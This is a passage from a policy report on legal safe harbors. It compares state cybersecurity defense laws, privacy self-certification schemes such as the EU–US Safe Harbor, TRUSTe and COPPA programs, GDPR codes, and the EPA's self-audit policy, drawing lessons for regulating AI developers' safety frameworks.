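Utah's law is similar to Ohio's but provides three separate defenses, as Byte Back's *Utah Gets a New Data Breach Defense Law* (2021) explains. It also requires a company only to comply "reasonably" with its program (Utah Legislature, 2021), whereas Ohio's law requires compliance without that qualifier. A company that missed one scheduled training session might therefore find it easier to claim a defense in Utah. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had wanted a broad law in Utah. Its model bill, *Safe Harbor for Cybersecurity Program* (2019), would have covered claims based on statutes and contracts as well as torts.

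Connecticut's act gives much less protection. It bars only punitive damages, according to the Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021). Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 21-119* (2021), even that protection is lost if the security failure resulted from "gross negligence or wilful or wanton conduct". Since courts rarely award punitive damages for ordinary carelessness, this exception removes most of the act's protection.

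Texas made a similar choice in *S.B. No. 2610* (2025). Under that law, the payroll company's victims could still recover their $4 million, but not any punitive damages. The bill as introduced applied to businesses of any size, but the enacted version excludes the large companies that could most easily afford both good security and the damages.

In Iowa, a program is large enough if running it costs at least as much as the company's latest estimate of its "maximum probable loss", roughly the possible damage multiplied by its probability. If the payroll company estimates a 10 percent chance of a $4 million loss, it must spend at least $400,000, but only $40,000 if it estimates a 1 percent chance. The company can therefore lower its requirement with an optimistic estimate, even though the framework comes from outside.

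Tennessee bars class actions over a cybersecurity incident unless the company was grossly negligent or acted willfully, and it doesn't require a cybersecurity program in return. Each of the 40,000 victims could still sue alone, but few people would sue over $100. A law that limits only the form of a suit can therefore remove nearly all of a company's liability.

Florida came close to enacting a complete shield in 2024. Under a Senate bill, companies that proved they met its requirements would not be liable in connection with a cybersecurity incident. Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the House version, objecting that protecting companies for substantial compliance would encourage them to do the minimum and could leave consumers without adequate recourse. Legislators tried again in 2025 with a proposal that would also have kept certain failures from serving as evidence of fault.

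The federal health care law amended the HITECH Act, a 2009 law on electronic health records, to require the Department of Health and Human Services to consider an organization's "recognized security practices" when setting fines, conducting audits or negotiating settlements. It does not affect lawsuits by patients. The organization must show that it had the practices in place for at least the previous twelve months, so a hospital gains nothing by adopting a good policy the week before a breach or the day after. SB 3444 had no comparable rule against last-minute changes.

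The hospital can choose its practices from NIST's work, guidance written for the health sector and other recognized programs, as long as they are consistent with the existing federal security rule. The department may not increase a fine because a hospital has no such practices. This is a modest reward for meeting a flexible standard, and the hospital must still comply with the existing rule.

### How much the outside standards require

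Naming an outside standard prevents a company from leaving out topics it finds inconvenient, but many of these standards let the company decide how much protection is enough.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework describes outcomes, such as identifying weaknesses in a company's systems, and lets the company decide which to pursue and how. The company can write a "target profile" that reflects its own priorities and the risk it is willing to accept. ISO 27001, the main standard in the ISO family, requires a company to set its own criteria for accepting risk. Its annex lists 93 possible controls, and the company may omit any of them if it explains why. A company could explain its omissions honestly and still accept more risk than its customers would have.

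The CIS Controls are more specific than NIST's framework. Their basic level, Implementation Group 1, has 56 safeguards, one of which is to install operating system updates at least monthly. If the payroll company had adopted that list but updated its computers only every six months, anyone with its records could see the failure. If it had adopted NIST's framework and decided to accept the risk of slower updates, victims would have to argue that its program no longer "reasonably" conformed.

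Because of this difference, a larger business in Texas could end up with fewer fixed duties than a smaller one. A business with 20 to 99 employees needs to meet "moderate requirements", which include the 56 basic safeguards. A business with 100 to 249 employees must conform to a listed framework, but it can choose one that leaves most controls to its own judgment. It may even use "other similar frameworks or standards of the cybersecurity industry", and Texas doesn't specify who decides whether a framework is similar. Utah seems to have been stricter about its list, because it left out NIST's Cybersecurity Framework but included NIST's more detailed controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021).

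The word "reasonably" gives courts some room to reject lax choices. A judge could find that a payroll company holding bank details had set its risk tolerance so high that its program did not reasonably conform to the named standard. Ohio also requires the program to be designed to protect against anticipated threats. Applying these tests takes some of the judgment that courts exercise in negligence cases, which makes the protection less certain. More specific requirements would make it more certain, but they go out of date faster.

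The year allowed for catching up can also protect a company that lacks a safeguard the standard now includes. Suppose a standards body adds a safeguard in response to a new kind of attack, and the payroll company, which hasn't adopted it, suffers that attack eleven months later. The company keeps its defense even if the safeguard was cheap and all its competitors had adopted it. Standards bodies can also be slow. NIST published version 1.1 of its framework in 2018 and version 2.0 in 2024, so with the extra year, a company in Ohio could have relied on the older text for almost seven years. Utah shortens the delay in some cases. When regulations on its list change, the company must adapt within a reasonable time that depends partly on the urgency of the risk, according to FindLaw's *Components of a cybersecurity program eligible for an affirmative defense*.

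The organizations that write standards may have their own reasons to support these laws. In *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State*, the Center for Internet Security praised Texas for incorporating frameworks like its own CIS Controls. Legal protection will attract more users to a standard, and where companies can choose among several, the easiest may attract the most. That is only a possibility, and the CIS Controls are more specific than most standards. But unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, which could rewrite their own thresholds, the payroll company cannot rewrite the CIS Controls.

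### Hospital encryption and the reward for one visible precaution

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. Many states' breach notification laws exempted companies from telling people about lost data if it was encrypted, an early reward for adopting one safeguard. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, 2011) compared American hospitals' use of encryption software with publicly reported losses of patient data.

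They found no evidence that encryption reduced reported losses. Reported cases of internal fraud and lost computer equipment increased with its use. Encryption does little to stop misuse by employees who are authorized to read the records, and it fails if staff manage passwords badly or copy files to an unprotected laptop. Staff may also have become less careful with equipment they believed was safe.

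The result doesn't show that encryption causes data loss. Hospitals that adopted encryption may have had more digital records to lose or may have been responding to earlier problems, and Miller and Tucker also found that digitizing records was associated with more breaches. Counts of reported incidents don't measure how much harm each one did, and a stolen laptop is much less dangerous if nobody can read its data. But the notification exemptions should have reduced the number of losses that hospitals with encryption had to report, so it is still surprising that the number didn't fall.

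Weil's worry that companies will focus on the precautions a rule lists is most serious when the rule rewards only one precaution. The state cybersecurity laws reduce this risk by requiring a whole program instead of a single measure. But a company can still satisfy a broad framework with well-kept documents on every topic while spending too little on the topics that are hard for outsiders to check.

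### The 2026 telecommunications bill

Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a federal bill in September 2026 that would have government and industry write the standard together. They were responding to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that Biden administration officials thought basic measures, such as prompt updates and stronger protection of administrators' accounts, would have made the campaign much harder.

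The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026) would create a working group within the Commerce Department. Its members would come from seven federal bodies, phone companies, equipment makers, software providers, state and local governments, and universities. The group would write voluntary best practices within 18 months and review them every two years or after a major incident. It would also set criteria for independent assessors, who could certify that a company had implemented and maintained the practices. Certification would let a company show that it conforms before a breach occurs, which would address the problem Vorys identified in Ohio.

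The industry would have considerable influence over these practices, though no single company could edit them. The members from outside the federal government would choose one of the two co-chairs, and the group would normally decide by majority vote. A conflict-of-interest rule would keep members out of votes from which their employers "would directly and materially benefit". If applied loosely, that rule would let phone companies help set the minimum required of them, though a strict application might exclude every phone company from voting on practices that would limit its own liability.

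The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, opposes the bill because it would limit both companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them. Alan Butler, its executive director, argues in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that the timing is especially bad because people now find security flaws much faster with AI systems, so companies need stronger reasons to fix them quickly. The limit on state enforcement makes the bill broader than Ohio's law, which still lets a regulator act after victims have lost their claims.

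Warner argued that networks would be more resilient if companies adopted best practices, and called the bill "a good start". Starks (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* that Cruz said voluntary practices could keep pace with threats, while federal mandates quickly become outdated. Both arguments support writing the practices, but Congress could do that without limiting anyone's liability. Cruz's point about speed also partly counts against the bill, because a practice that was adequate at the last two-year review could protect a company from suits over a newer attack.

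A better argument for the liability limits is that companies need a reason to adopt voluntary practices. Warner himself had criticized the Federal Communications Commission for scrapping mandatory rules, warning that voluntary codes without penalties would let the hacking continue. In 2024, a federal telecommunications advisory committee was already considering liability protection as an incentive (Friedman, 2024, *Telecom advisory panel to propose establishing incentives, liability protections*). The scrapped rules would have required companies to secure their networks and certify each year that they had created a risk management plan, but a company could presumably have certified a poor plan.

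The bill's future is uncertain. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee advanced it on November 18, 2026, while Democrats boycotted the meeting, apparently more over a disputed nomination than over the bill. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* that Democrats will control the committee from January. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

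### AI laws that name NIST's framework

Texas and Colorado have written laws that apply the same method to AI. Both laws refer to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Neither law protects a developer from negligence claims like those of the worm's victims.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, user feedback or certain other means that don't require it to follow a risk framework. It can also rely on an internal review, but only if it substantially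 complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized risk framework.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, aimed to prevent discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It offered a defense to companies that discovered a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, cured it, and complied with NIST's AI framework, an ISO standard for managing AI or an equivalent. This was stricter than Texas's law because a company had to both cure the violation and follow a framework, however it found the violation. Legislators later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 while they considered rewriting it.

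The requirement to cure a violation works better for a discriminatory hiring tool than for a catastrophic attack. A company can correct the tool and reconsider the applicants it rejected, but it cannot undo the damage after a worm has destroyed $1 billion of property.

Even without these laws, NIST's AI framework may matter in negligence cases, where Kierans and colleagues argue it could influence how a court decides what reasonable care required. They also think NIST should strengthen it, for example by requiring organizations to document how they weigh risks against other goals and why. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so a developer can follow it closely and still choose a very lax threshold for releasing a dangerous model. To qualify for a future safe harbor based on this framework, frontier developers would have to cover its topics and keep better records, but they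 would still decide how much risk the public should bear.

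## Data protection: self-written promises and self-chosen certifiers

In the United States, a company that breaks its own privacy policy can face legal action even if no law dictated what the policy promised. California's SB 53 applies the same idea to AI developers' frameworks. Regulators have also given favorable treatment to companies that certify themselves or choose a private body to certify them. Some of these arrangements have lasted long enough for researchers to count how many companies met the terms.

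### How the FTC enforces privacy policies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions. If a weather app promises never to sell its users' locations and then sells them to advertisers, the FTC can sue over the false promise even if no statute covers location data.

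If the policy had said that the app "may share information with selected partners", the same sale would have broken no promise. A company that published nothing might be safer still. *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008) quotes an assessment that it was doubtful whether the FTC had jurisdiction over companies that never published a required privacy statement. So if two companies treat data identically, the one that promises less runs the smaller legal risk.

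Saying little isn't a complete defense. The FTC can treat the omission of an important fact as deceptive. It can also call a practice unfair, whatever the policy promised, if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. But proving injury usually takes more work than comparing a company's conduct with a sentence on its website. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information about its residents to post a privacy policy, but companies still decide how much to promise in it.

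The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. According to the FTC, the maximum in 2014 was $16,000 per violation, but the total can be large. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order by misdescribing how it tracked users of Apple's Safari browser. SB 53, by contrast, allows fines for a first violation.

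Customers put little pressure on the wording of privacy policies. *Privacy Harms and the Effectiveness of the Notice and Choice Framework* (Reidenberg, Russell and colleagues, 2014) cites research showing that consumers rarely read them. Christopher Bradley, in a paper presented in Public Citizen's *What to do about privacy policies?*, says that most of the interpreting happens inside the company, when managers decide whether a new use of data fits the policy. He says that how much a policy constrains the company depends on whether it is clear enough to protect consumers even when read in the company's favor.

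Researchers have tried to measure that clarity. *Usable Privacy Policies*, a 2017 presentation, sorts vague terms into four groups. Conditions such as "as needed" leave unclear what triggers an action. Generalizations such as "typically" blur what a statement covers. Modal words such as "may" leave open whether anything will happen, and loose quantities such as "certain information" leave open how much. *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of such terms and a method for scoring how vague one policy is relative to another. The researchers applied the method with automated language analysis and used two benchmarks to compare government-required disclosures with those that companies write for the market.

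A regulator could use scores like these to decide which companies to investigate first, and could screen AI developers' frameworks the same way. However, a framework with a low score for vagueness is not necessarily strict, since a statement such as "We test no models" contains no vague terms.

Some companies say their privacy policies meet an outside guideline, which should hold them to a stricter standard than promises they write themselves. Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, examined 249 policies and found that only 27 percent claimed to comply with a specific guideline. Those policies were generally inconsistent with the guideline's requirements. Anyone could have found the inconsistencies by comparing the two documents, so the companies apparently expected few people to compare them.

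### Self-certification under the EU–US Safe Harbor

European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately, and the United States has no general privacy law. In 2000, the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce agreed on a compromise called the Safe Harbor. An American company could receive European data if it promised to follow seven principles on matters such as notice, security and the handling of complaints. The company had to certify itself to the Department of Commerce every year, declare in a public privacy policy that it followed the principles, and name an independent body to resolve disputes.

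The Safe Harbor principles set minimum requirements that no company could change, but each company judged for itself whether it met them. In October 2008, Connolly's consulting firm, Galexia, reviewed the whole membership list. It checked only compliance with the principle on enforcement and dispute resolution, along with basic facts such as whether a membership was current.

| Check | Entries removed | Entries left |
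|---|---|---|
| All entries on the list | – | 1,597 |
| Duplicate or irrelevant entry | 26 | 1,571 |
| Membership had lapsed | 462 | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy unreachable, or did not mention the Safe Harbor | 184 | 925 |
| Policy named no body to resolve disputes | 279 | 646 |
| Dispute body too expensive for consumers | 107 | 539 |
| False or outdated claim about a dispute body or privacy seal | 34 | 505 |
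| Policy available only on request or with a password | 151 | 354 |
| Misleading seal or claim of official certification | 6 | 348 |

Only 31 percent of the 1,109 current members passed. Some of the checks are debatable. A company that transferred only its own employees' records might have had good reason to show its policy only to them, and companies that chose an expensive arbitrator did still provide a way to resolve disputes. (The cheapest case before the American Arbitration Association would have cost $1,430.) But even if all 258 entries that failed on those two grounds had met the other requirements and were counted as passing, 45 percent of current members would still have failed a test that covered only one of the seven principles.

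The shortest policy was one sentence, in which the company said its privacy measures "exceed Safe Harbor requirements". Another 206 organizations falsely claimed on their websites to be members, and more than half of those claims were over a year out of date.

In 2008, Connolly found no sign that American authorities had acted on any of the false claims. The FTC brought its first six cases in 2009, and it later included Safe Harbor complaints in its actions against Google, Facebook and MySpace. In early 2014, it settled with twelve more companies that had let their certifications lapse while still displaying the Safe Harbor icon, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2014). These lapses were much easier to prove than a failure to follow the principles, because an investigator only had to compare a website with a list.

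Enforcement seems to have had little effect on false claims. In *EU/US Safe Harbor*, notes for testimony to a European Parliament committee, Connolly (2013) counted 427, about twice as many as in 2008. The scheme had grown to nearly 3,000 members by then, so the share of claims that were false had fallen only slightly, from roughly one in six to one in seven. Connolly complained that the six companies in the 2009 cases were small and that the FTC had imposed no real sanctions on them. Members had improved in other ways, with more than 90 percent now having a public privacy policy, although over 30 percent still gave no details of a dispute body.

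In October 2015, the EU's Court of Justice struck the arrangement down in a case that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had started over Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The main problem was government surveillance, because the principles bound companies but not American intelligence agencies, and gave way to national security requirements. The court held that giving public authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. It also objected that Europeans had no legal way to see or correct the data those authorities held, and that the Commission had wrongly limited the powers of national privacy regulators.

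The court held that self-certification can be reliable, but only if effective supervision makes it possible to detect and punish violations in practice. Galexia's counts suggest that the Safe Harbor fell well short of that standard. However, the judgment was not about self-certification alone, because it also concerned surveillance that even perfect supervision of the companies would not have stopped. Both successors to the Safe Harbor, the Privacy Shield and the current Data Privacy Framework, kept self-certification.

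### Edelman's test of privacy seals

Many Safe Harbor members also displayed a seal from a private certifier, most often TRUSTe. The seals did not guarantee much, since certifiers had confirmed the membership of 36 of the 206 organizations that falsely claimed to belong in 2008. Companies chose and paid their certifiers, as they do with most auditors.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether a seal helped consumers pick out safer websites. If seals are easy to get, the sites most eager for one may be those that consumers have most reason to distrust, a problem economists call adverse selection. A seal is informative only if

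P(trustworthy | seal) > P(trustworthy | no seal)

Edelman took the ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems entered a new email address into every form they found and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the certifiers' membership lists.

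By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, or 5.4 percent, compared with 2.5 percent of uncertified sites. The gap remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. Only 3 of the 287 sites with a competing seal, BBBOnLine, failed, or 1 percent, but with so few failures, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant.

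SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, which at the time placed no limit on how many emails a site could send or on bundled advertising software. A site could follow every rule and still count as untrustworthy. That makes the study weak evidence that certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules, but good evidence that the rules asked for too little. (Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and disclosed it.)

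TRUSTe (2006) had rejected the findings when an early version circulated. It said that 12 percent of applicants never earned certification and that every certified site had to change something first. TRUSTe evidently did some screening, but these figures don't show how sites behaved after certification. Edelman found reason to doubt that TRUSTe monitored certified sites. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything, and it had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years.

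Edelman also rated TRUSTe's past members by their later behavior. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. This is consistent with a certifier that built its reputation on careful companies and then sold certification to less careful ones. But some bad sites from the early years may have closed before SiteAdvisor could test them, which would exaggerate the decline in members' trustworthiness.

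BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Their maximum fees were similar, at $7,000 and $7,999 a year, so price probably doesn't explain why BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates. It had a backlog of applications and eventually closed its privacy program to new applicants. When companies can choose their certifier, a careful certifier may lose business simply because careful reviews are slow.

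### Safe harbor programs for children's privacy

Congress gave private certifiers a legal role in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The act applies mainly to websites and apps for children under 13, which must tell parents what data they collect and get their consent. The U.S. Code's *Safe harbors* provision treats a company as compliant if it follows self-regulatory guidelines that the FTC has approved.

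An industry group or other body writes the guidelines and submits them to the FTC with a comparison against each provision of the FTC's rule. The FTC invites public comment and decides within 180 days. According to eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, the guidelines must give children "substantially the same or greater protections" as the rule. The program must review every member at least once a year and discipline those that fall short. It needs the FTC's approval for any later change to the guidelines. When the FTC approved one program, Aristotle, in 2012, it explained that members mostly face the program's discipline instead of a formal FTC investigation.

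As written, these rules fix much of what was wrong with Illinois SB 3444. They set minimum content for the text, require an official to approve it, prevent anyone from loosening it just before a product launch, and require someone outside the company to check compliance every year. In practice, the problems came from these outside checkers.

TRUSTe ran one of the approved programs. In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement of charges that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013 while telling the public that it reviewed every company each year. The missed reviews were for its seals in general, not only the children's program. TRUSTe also let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it had become a for-profit company. It paid $200,000, less than $200 per missed review, and agreed to report to the FTC in more detail on its children's program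 and keep records for ten years.

New York's attorney general settled a second case with TRUSTe in April 2017. The state alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan "most or all" of 32 customers' websites for outside tracking technology on their children's pages (Hunton's *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to Settlement with New York Attorney General*, 2017). In other instances, TRUSTe allegedly took a customer's word that the tracking was legal (Kelley Drye's *Privacy Certification Program Settles COPPA Violations with NYAG*). If so, those customers were in effect certifying themselves, even though they had paid for an independent review.

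In August 2021, two decades after the rule took effect, Aristotle became the first program removed from the FTC's list. FTC staff had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members sufficiently, and found its response inadequate. Aristotle withdrew after the staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Samuel Levine, then acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, saw "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the programs that police them. Six programs remained, so Aristotle's former members could presumably apply to another.

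The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) tightened supervision of the programs. Their annual reviews of members must now expressly cover security as well as privacy. Each program must publish a list of the sites and services it has certified and update it every six months. Its annual report to the FTC must name every member, including those that left, and include copies of consumer complaints about violations of the guidelines. From 2028, programs must also report every three years on the technology they use to assess members.

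The FTC chose not to make the reviews themselves public, reasoning that they may contain confidential business information and that publication could deter programs from identifying problems that a member needs to fix. The second reason is serious, and it would apply equally to outside reviews of AI developers. But without the reviews, parents can check whether an app has a certificate but can't check how carefully anyone examined the app. The FTC already receives a summary of each program's results, and publishing those summaries would have given parents some information without exposing any one company.

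The FTC also adopted no specific rules on conflicts of interest. One commenter had objected that programs may sell compliance advice to the companies they oversee, and another that every program gains from having more members. PRIVO, an approved program, advertises consulting, certification and safe harbor coverage together in its *COPPA Rule Update 2026*. The FTC decided that it could monitor the problem well enough through the new reports, which must describe each program's business model. This was a modest response, given that one of its own officials had called the conflict clear four years earlier.

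### Codes of conduct and certification under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, offers companies less for joining a private scheme and supervises the schemes more closely. An industry association can write a code of conduct that explains what the law requires in its sector, but a national regulator must approve it. If the code covers several countries, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of the national regulators, also gives an opinion. Under the GDPR's chapter *Controller and processor*, the European Commission can then declare the code valid throughout the Union.

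For private companies, a separate monitoring body checks whether members follow the code. A regulator must first accredit that body, and can do so only if the body has shown that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. The monitor must act against members that break the code, suspending them if necessary, and tell the regulator what it did. The regulator can withdraw the accreditation if the monitor fails in its job. Certification works similarly. A regulator or an accredited certifier issues the certificate using officially approved criteria, and it lasts at most three years.

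A company that joins a code or earns a certificate can cite it as one piece of evidence that it complies with the GDPR, and regulators take it into account when they set fines. Unlike COPPA, the GDPR does not treat the company as compliant on that basis, and people whose data it misused can still claim compensation. A lax monitor therefore does less damage than a lax COPPA program, because the regulator can still enforce the GDPR against the company.

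Few industries have taken up the offer. CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), a map from the French privacy regulator, shows 21 approved codes across Europe as of April 2026, almost eight years after the GDPR took effect. They cover fields such as credit reporting, clinical research, cloud computing and the work of notaries. The true number is slightly higher, because the EDPB lists a code for German makers of water and heat meters that the map leaves out. Only one code has been added since CNIL's January edition, which also mentions GDPR-CARPA, a general-purpose certification scheme from Luxembourg. The number of codes doesn't show how many companies follow them, and a single code for cloud providers could affect a great many people.

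The small reward probably explains some of the low take-up. An association has to draft a code, get it approved and pay for monitoring, and its members still face the same regulator afterwards. An industry that stays out remains fully subject to the ordinary law, like the developer that declined a safe harbor because its floor was too high. The work of drafting may also matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, even though it also offers no immunity. The Commission had organized the drafting, and the companies only had to sign.

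## Environmental law: protection for finding and reporting one's own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations of environmental law. The policy covers violations of public rules such as emission limits, so a company can't earn leniency by promising less. By 2000, many states had gone further, letting companies keep their findings secret or escape penalties altogether.

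### Why a company might prefer not to look

The Coors Brewing Company paid for an expensive environmental review of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that beer spilled during production was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state's health department then sought more than $1 million in fines based on Coors's own disclosures. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) point out in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that the department would never have known about the violations if Coors hadn't looked for them.

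Environmental rules are so technical that a company often needs a review of this kind to tell whether it is complying. Occidental Petroleum estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four facilities in Texas. But the documents a review produces can help an investigator, and so can the employees who know what is in them.

The simpler case is a company that already knows what it has done. Suppose a leak causes $900,000 of harm and the regulator has a 30 percent chance of detecting it. A fine of $3 million makes the company's expected fine equal to the harm. The regulator could instead fine any company that reports its own leak $900,000. This would deter leaks equally well, because the company's expected fine would be the same. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of this approach. The regulator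 saves the cost of detecting violators who report themselves, and those violators face a certain fine instead of the risk of a larger one.

Pfaff and Sanchirico study a company that must investigate to learn what is wrong. In their main example, the chance of detection is 30 percent if the company has investigated and 15 percent if it hasn't. With the same $3 million fine, a company that never looks for its leak expects to pay $450,000. If the repair costs $300,000, finding and repairing the leak saves the company $150,000 but saves society $600,000, so the company won't pay for a $200,000 investigation even though it would be well worth it for society. If the repair costs $1 million, which is more than the harm, the company has even less reason to look, because investigating would double its expected fine and reveal nothing worth repairing.

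Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is to fine companies more if they did not investigate. With a $6 million fine, a company that never looked would also expect to pay $900,000, so finding and repairing the leak would save it the full $600,000. But a regulator can seldom observe how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three indirect signs.

How the regulator found the violation is one sign of whether the company had investigated itself. In their example, incriminating documents play a part in 70 percent of the cases against companies that investigated and 20 percent of the cases against companies that didn't. If the fine were $1.2 million when such a document turns up and $7.2 million when none does, both kinds of company would expect to pay $900,000. This is the opposite of the usual intuition that a damning memo should increase the penalty.

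A regulator could also reduce the penalty when a company discloses a violation, but a company might then report its smaller violations to draw attention away from a serious one. This approach also saves less money than it seems to, because the regulator still needs enough inspectors to make the threat of detection credible.

The remaining proposal, "inverse negligence", penalizes ignorance by adding a fine when the regulator finds a violation that the company would have repaired if it had known about it. Under Illinois SB 3444, by contrast, ignorance would have helped a developer by making recklessness harder to prove.

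### The Audit Policy's nine conditions

The EPA adopted its Audit Policy in December 1995 and published the current version, *Incentives for Self-Policing*, in 2000. The policy divides a civil penalty into two parts. The "gravity-based" part punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. The rest recovers the "economic benefit", the money the company gained by not complying. The EPA waives the whole gravity-based part for a company that meets nine conditions.

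| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system |
| Voluntary discovery | It did not find the violation through monitoring that a law, permit or order already required |
| Prompt disclosure | It told the EPA in writing within 21 days |
| Independent discovery | It came forward before an inspection, a lawsuit, a whistleblower's report or imminent discovery by a regulator |
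| Correction | It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and remedied any harm |
| Prevention | It agreed in writing to take steps against a recurrence |
| No repeat violations | It had no closely related violation at the same facility within three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities within five |
| No excluded violation | The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no court order or settlement |
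| Cooperation | It gave the EPA the information needed to apply the policy |

A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75 percent reduction in the part of the penalty based on the violation's gravity. Suppose a factory saved $60,000 by installing pollution controls late, and the EPA would normally seek another $400,000 for gravity. The factory pays $60,000 if it meets all nine conditions, $160,000 if it found the problem by chance but meets the other eight, and $460,000 if it doesn't qualify.

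The EPA gives two reasons for keeping the right to recover the $60,000. A company that expects to lose whatever it gains from delay has a reason to comply on time, much as taxpayers who pay late expect to owe interest. Recovery also protects competitors that paid for pollution controls when the law required. The agency may waive this part too if the amount is insignificant.

The 21 days start when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so executives can't extend the deadline by staying uninformed. The EPA generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the last eight conditions and acted in good faith, but it may still recommend prosecuting individual managers. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The policy is only guidance, so a company can't enforce it in court if the EPA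 departs from it.

A company writes its own procedures for preventing and detecting violations as part of its compliance management system, and the EPA checks whether they amount to due diligence. But weak procedures don't reduce the company's legal duties. A factory that audits carelessly will miss violations, and it gets no penalty reduction for those an inspector finds first. An AI developer protected for following its own framework, however, can remove a promise from the framework, and conduct that would have broken the promise is then no longer a violation.

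The policy also covers only penalties that the government could seek. A family whose well the factory contaminated keeps whatever claim it has.

### How much companies use it

Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* counts 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering violations at 957 facilities. EPA offers special terms to companies that have just bought a facility and want to correct problems they inherited. The earlier total averages about 1,100 facilities a year, so use of the policy in 2025 looks close to the long-run average, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same things.

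The EPA has denied relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. In one case, a release forced the surrounding community to evacuate, and in another an employee died. The low number may mean that the agency is lenient, but it could equally mean that companies with serious violations don't apply. The violations that companies disclose tend to be minor compared with those the EPA finds itself (*Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002). Many of the disclosed violations involve paperwork, such as failing to report toxic emissions or label hazardous materials, although some companies have admitted to illegal waste shipments or missing pollution controls.

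Companies also seem to report more when they expect an inspection. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, summarize their earlier finding that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when the EPA had singled out their industry. In one such campaign, the agency wrote to small steel mills offering them a chance to disclose violations before inspections increased. The pattern could be partly because regulators inspect facilities they already suspect, which have more to disclose. Other research has found no sign that inspections and enforcement actions increased use of the policy.

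If the threat does matter, the policy will work less well when enforcement weakens. The EPA reported record enforcement results for 2025, but *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that former officials credited the previous administration and that environmental groups had found a historic downturn in enforcement. Both accounts could be true, since large cases can take years to produce penalties. Companies deciding whether to report a violation today will care more about the chance of a new case than about penalties from old ones.

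### State privilege and immunity laws

Cases like the one against Coors led businesses to call for legal protection, and several states provided it before the EPA adopted its Audit Policy. State laws offer two kinds of protection. An audit privilege keeps the contents of an environmental audit from being used as evidence. Immunity removes penalties for violations that a company discovers and corrects. Pfaff and Sanchirico counted 21 states with some form of privilege in 2000, including Colorado. Some of them also offered immunity.

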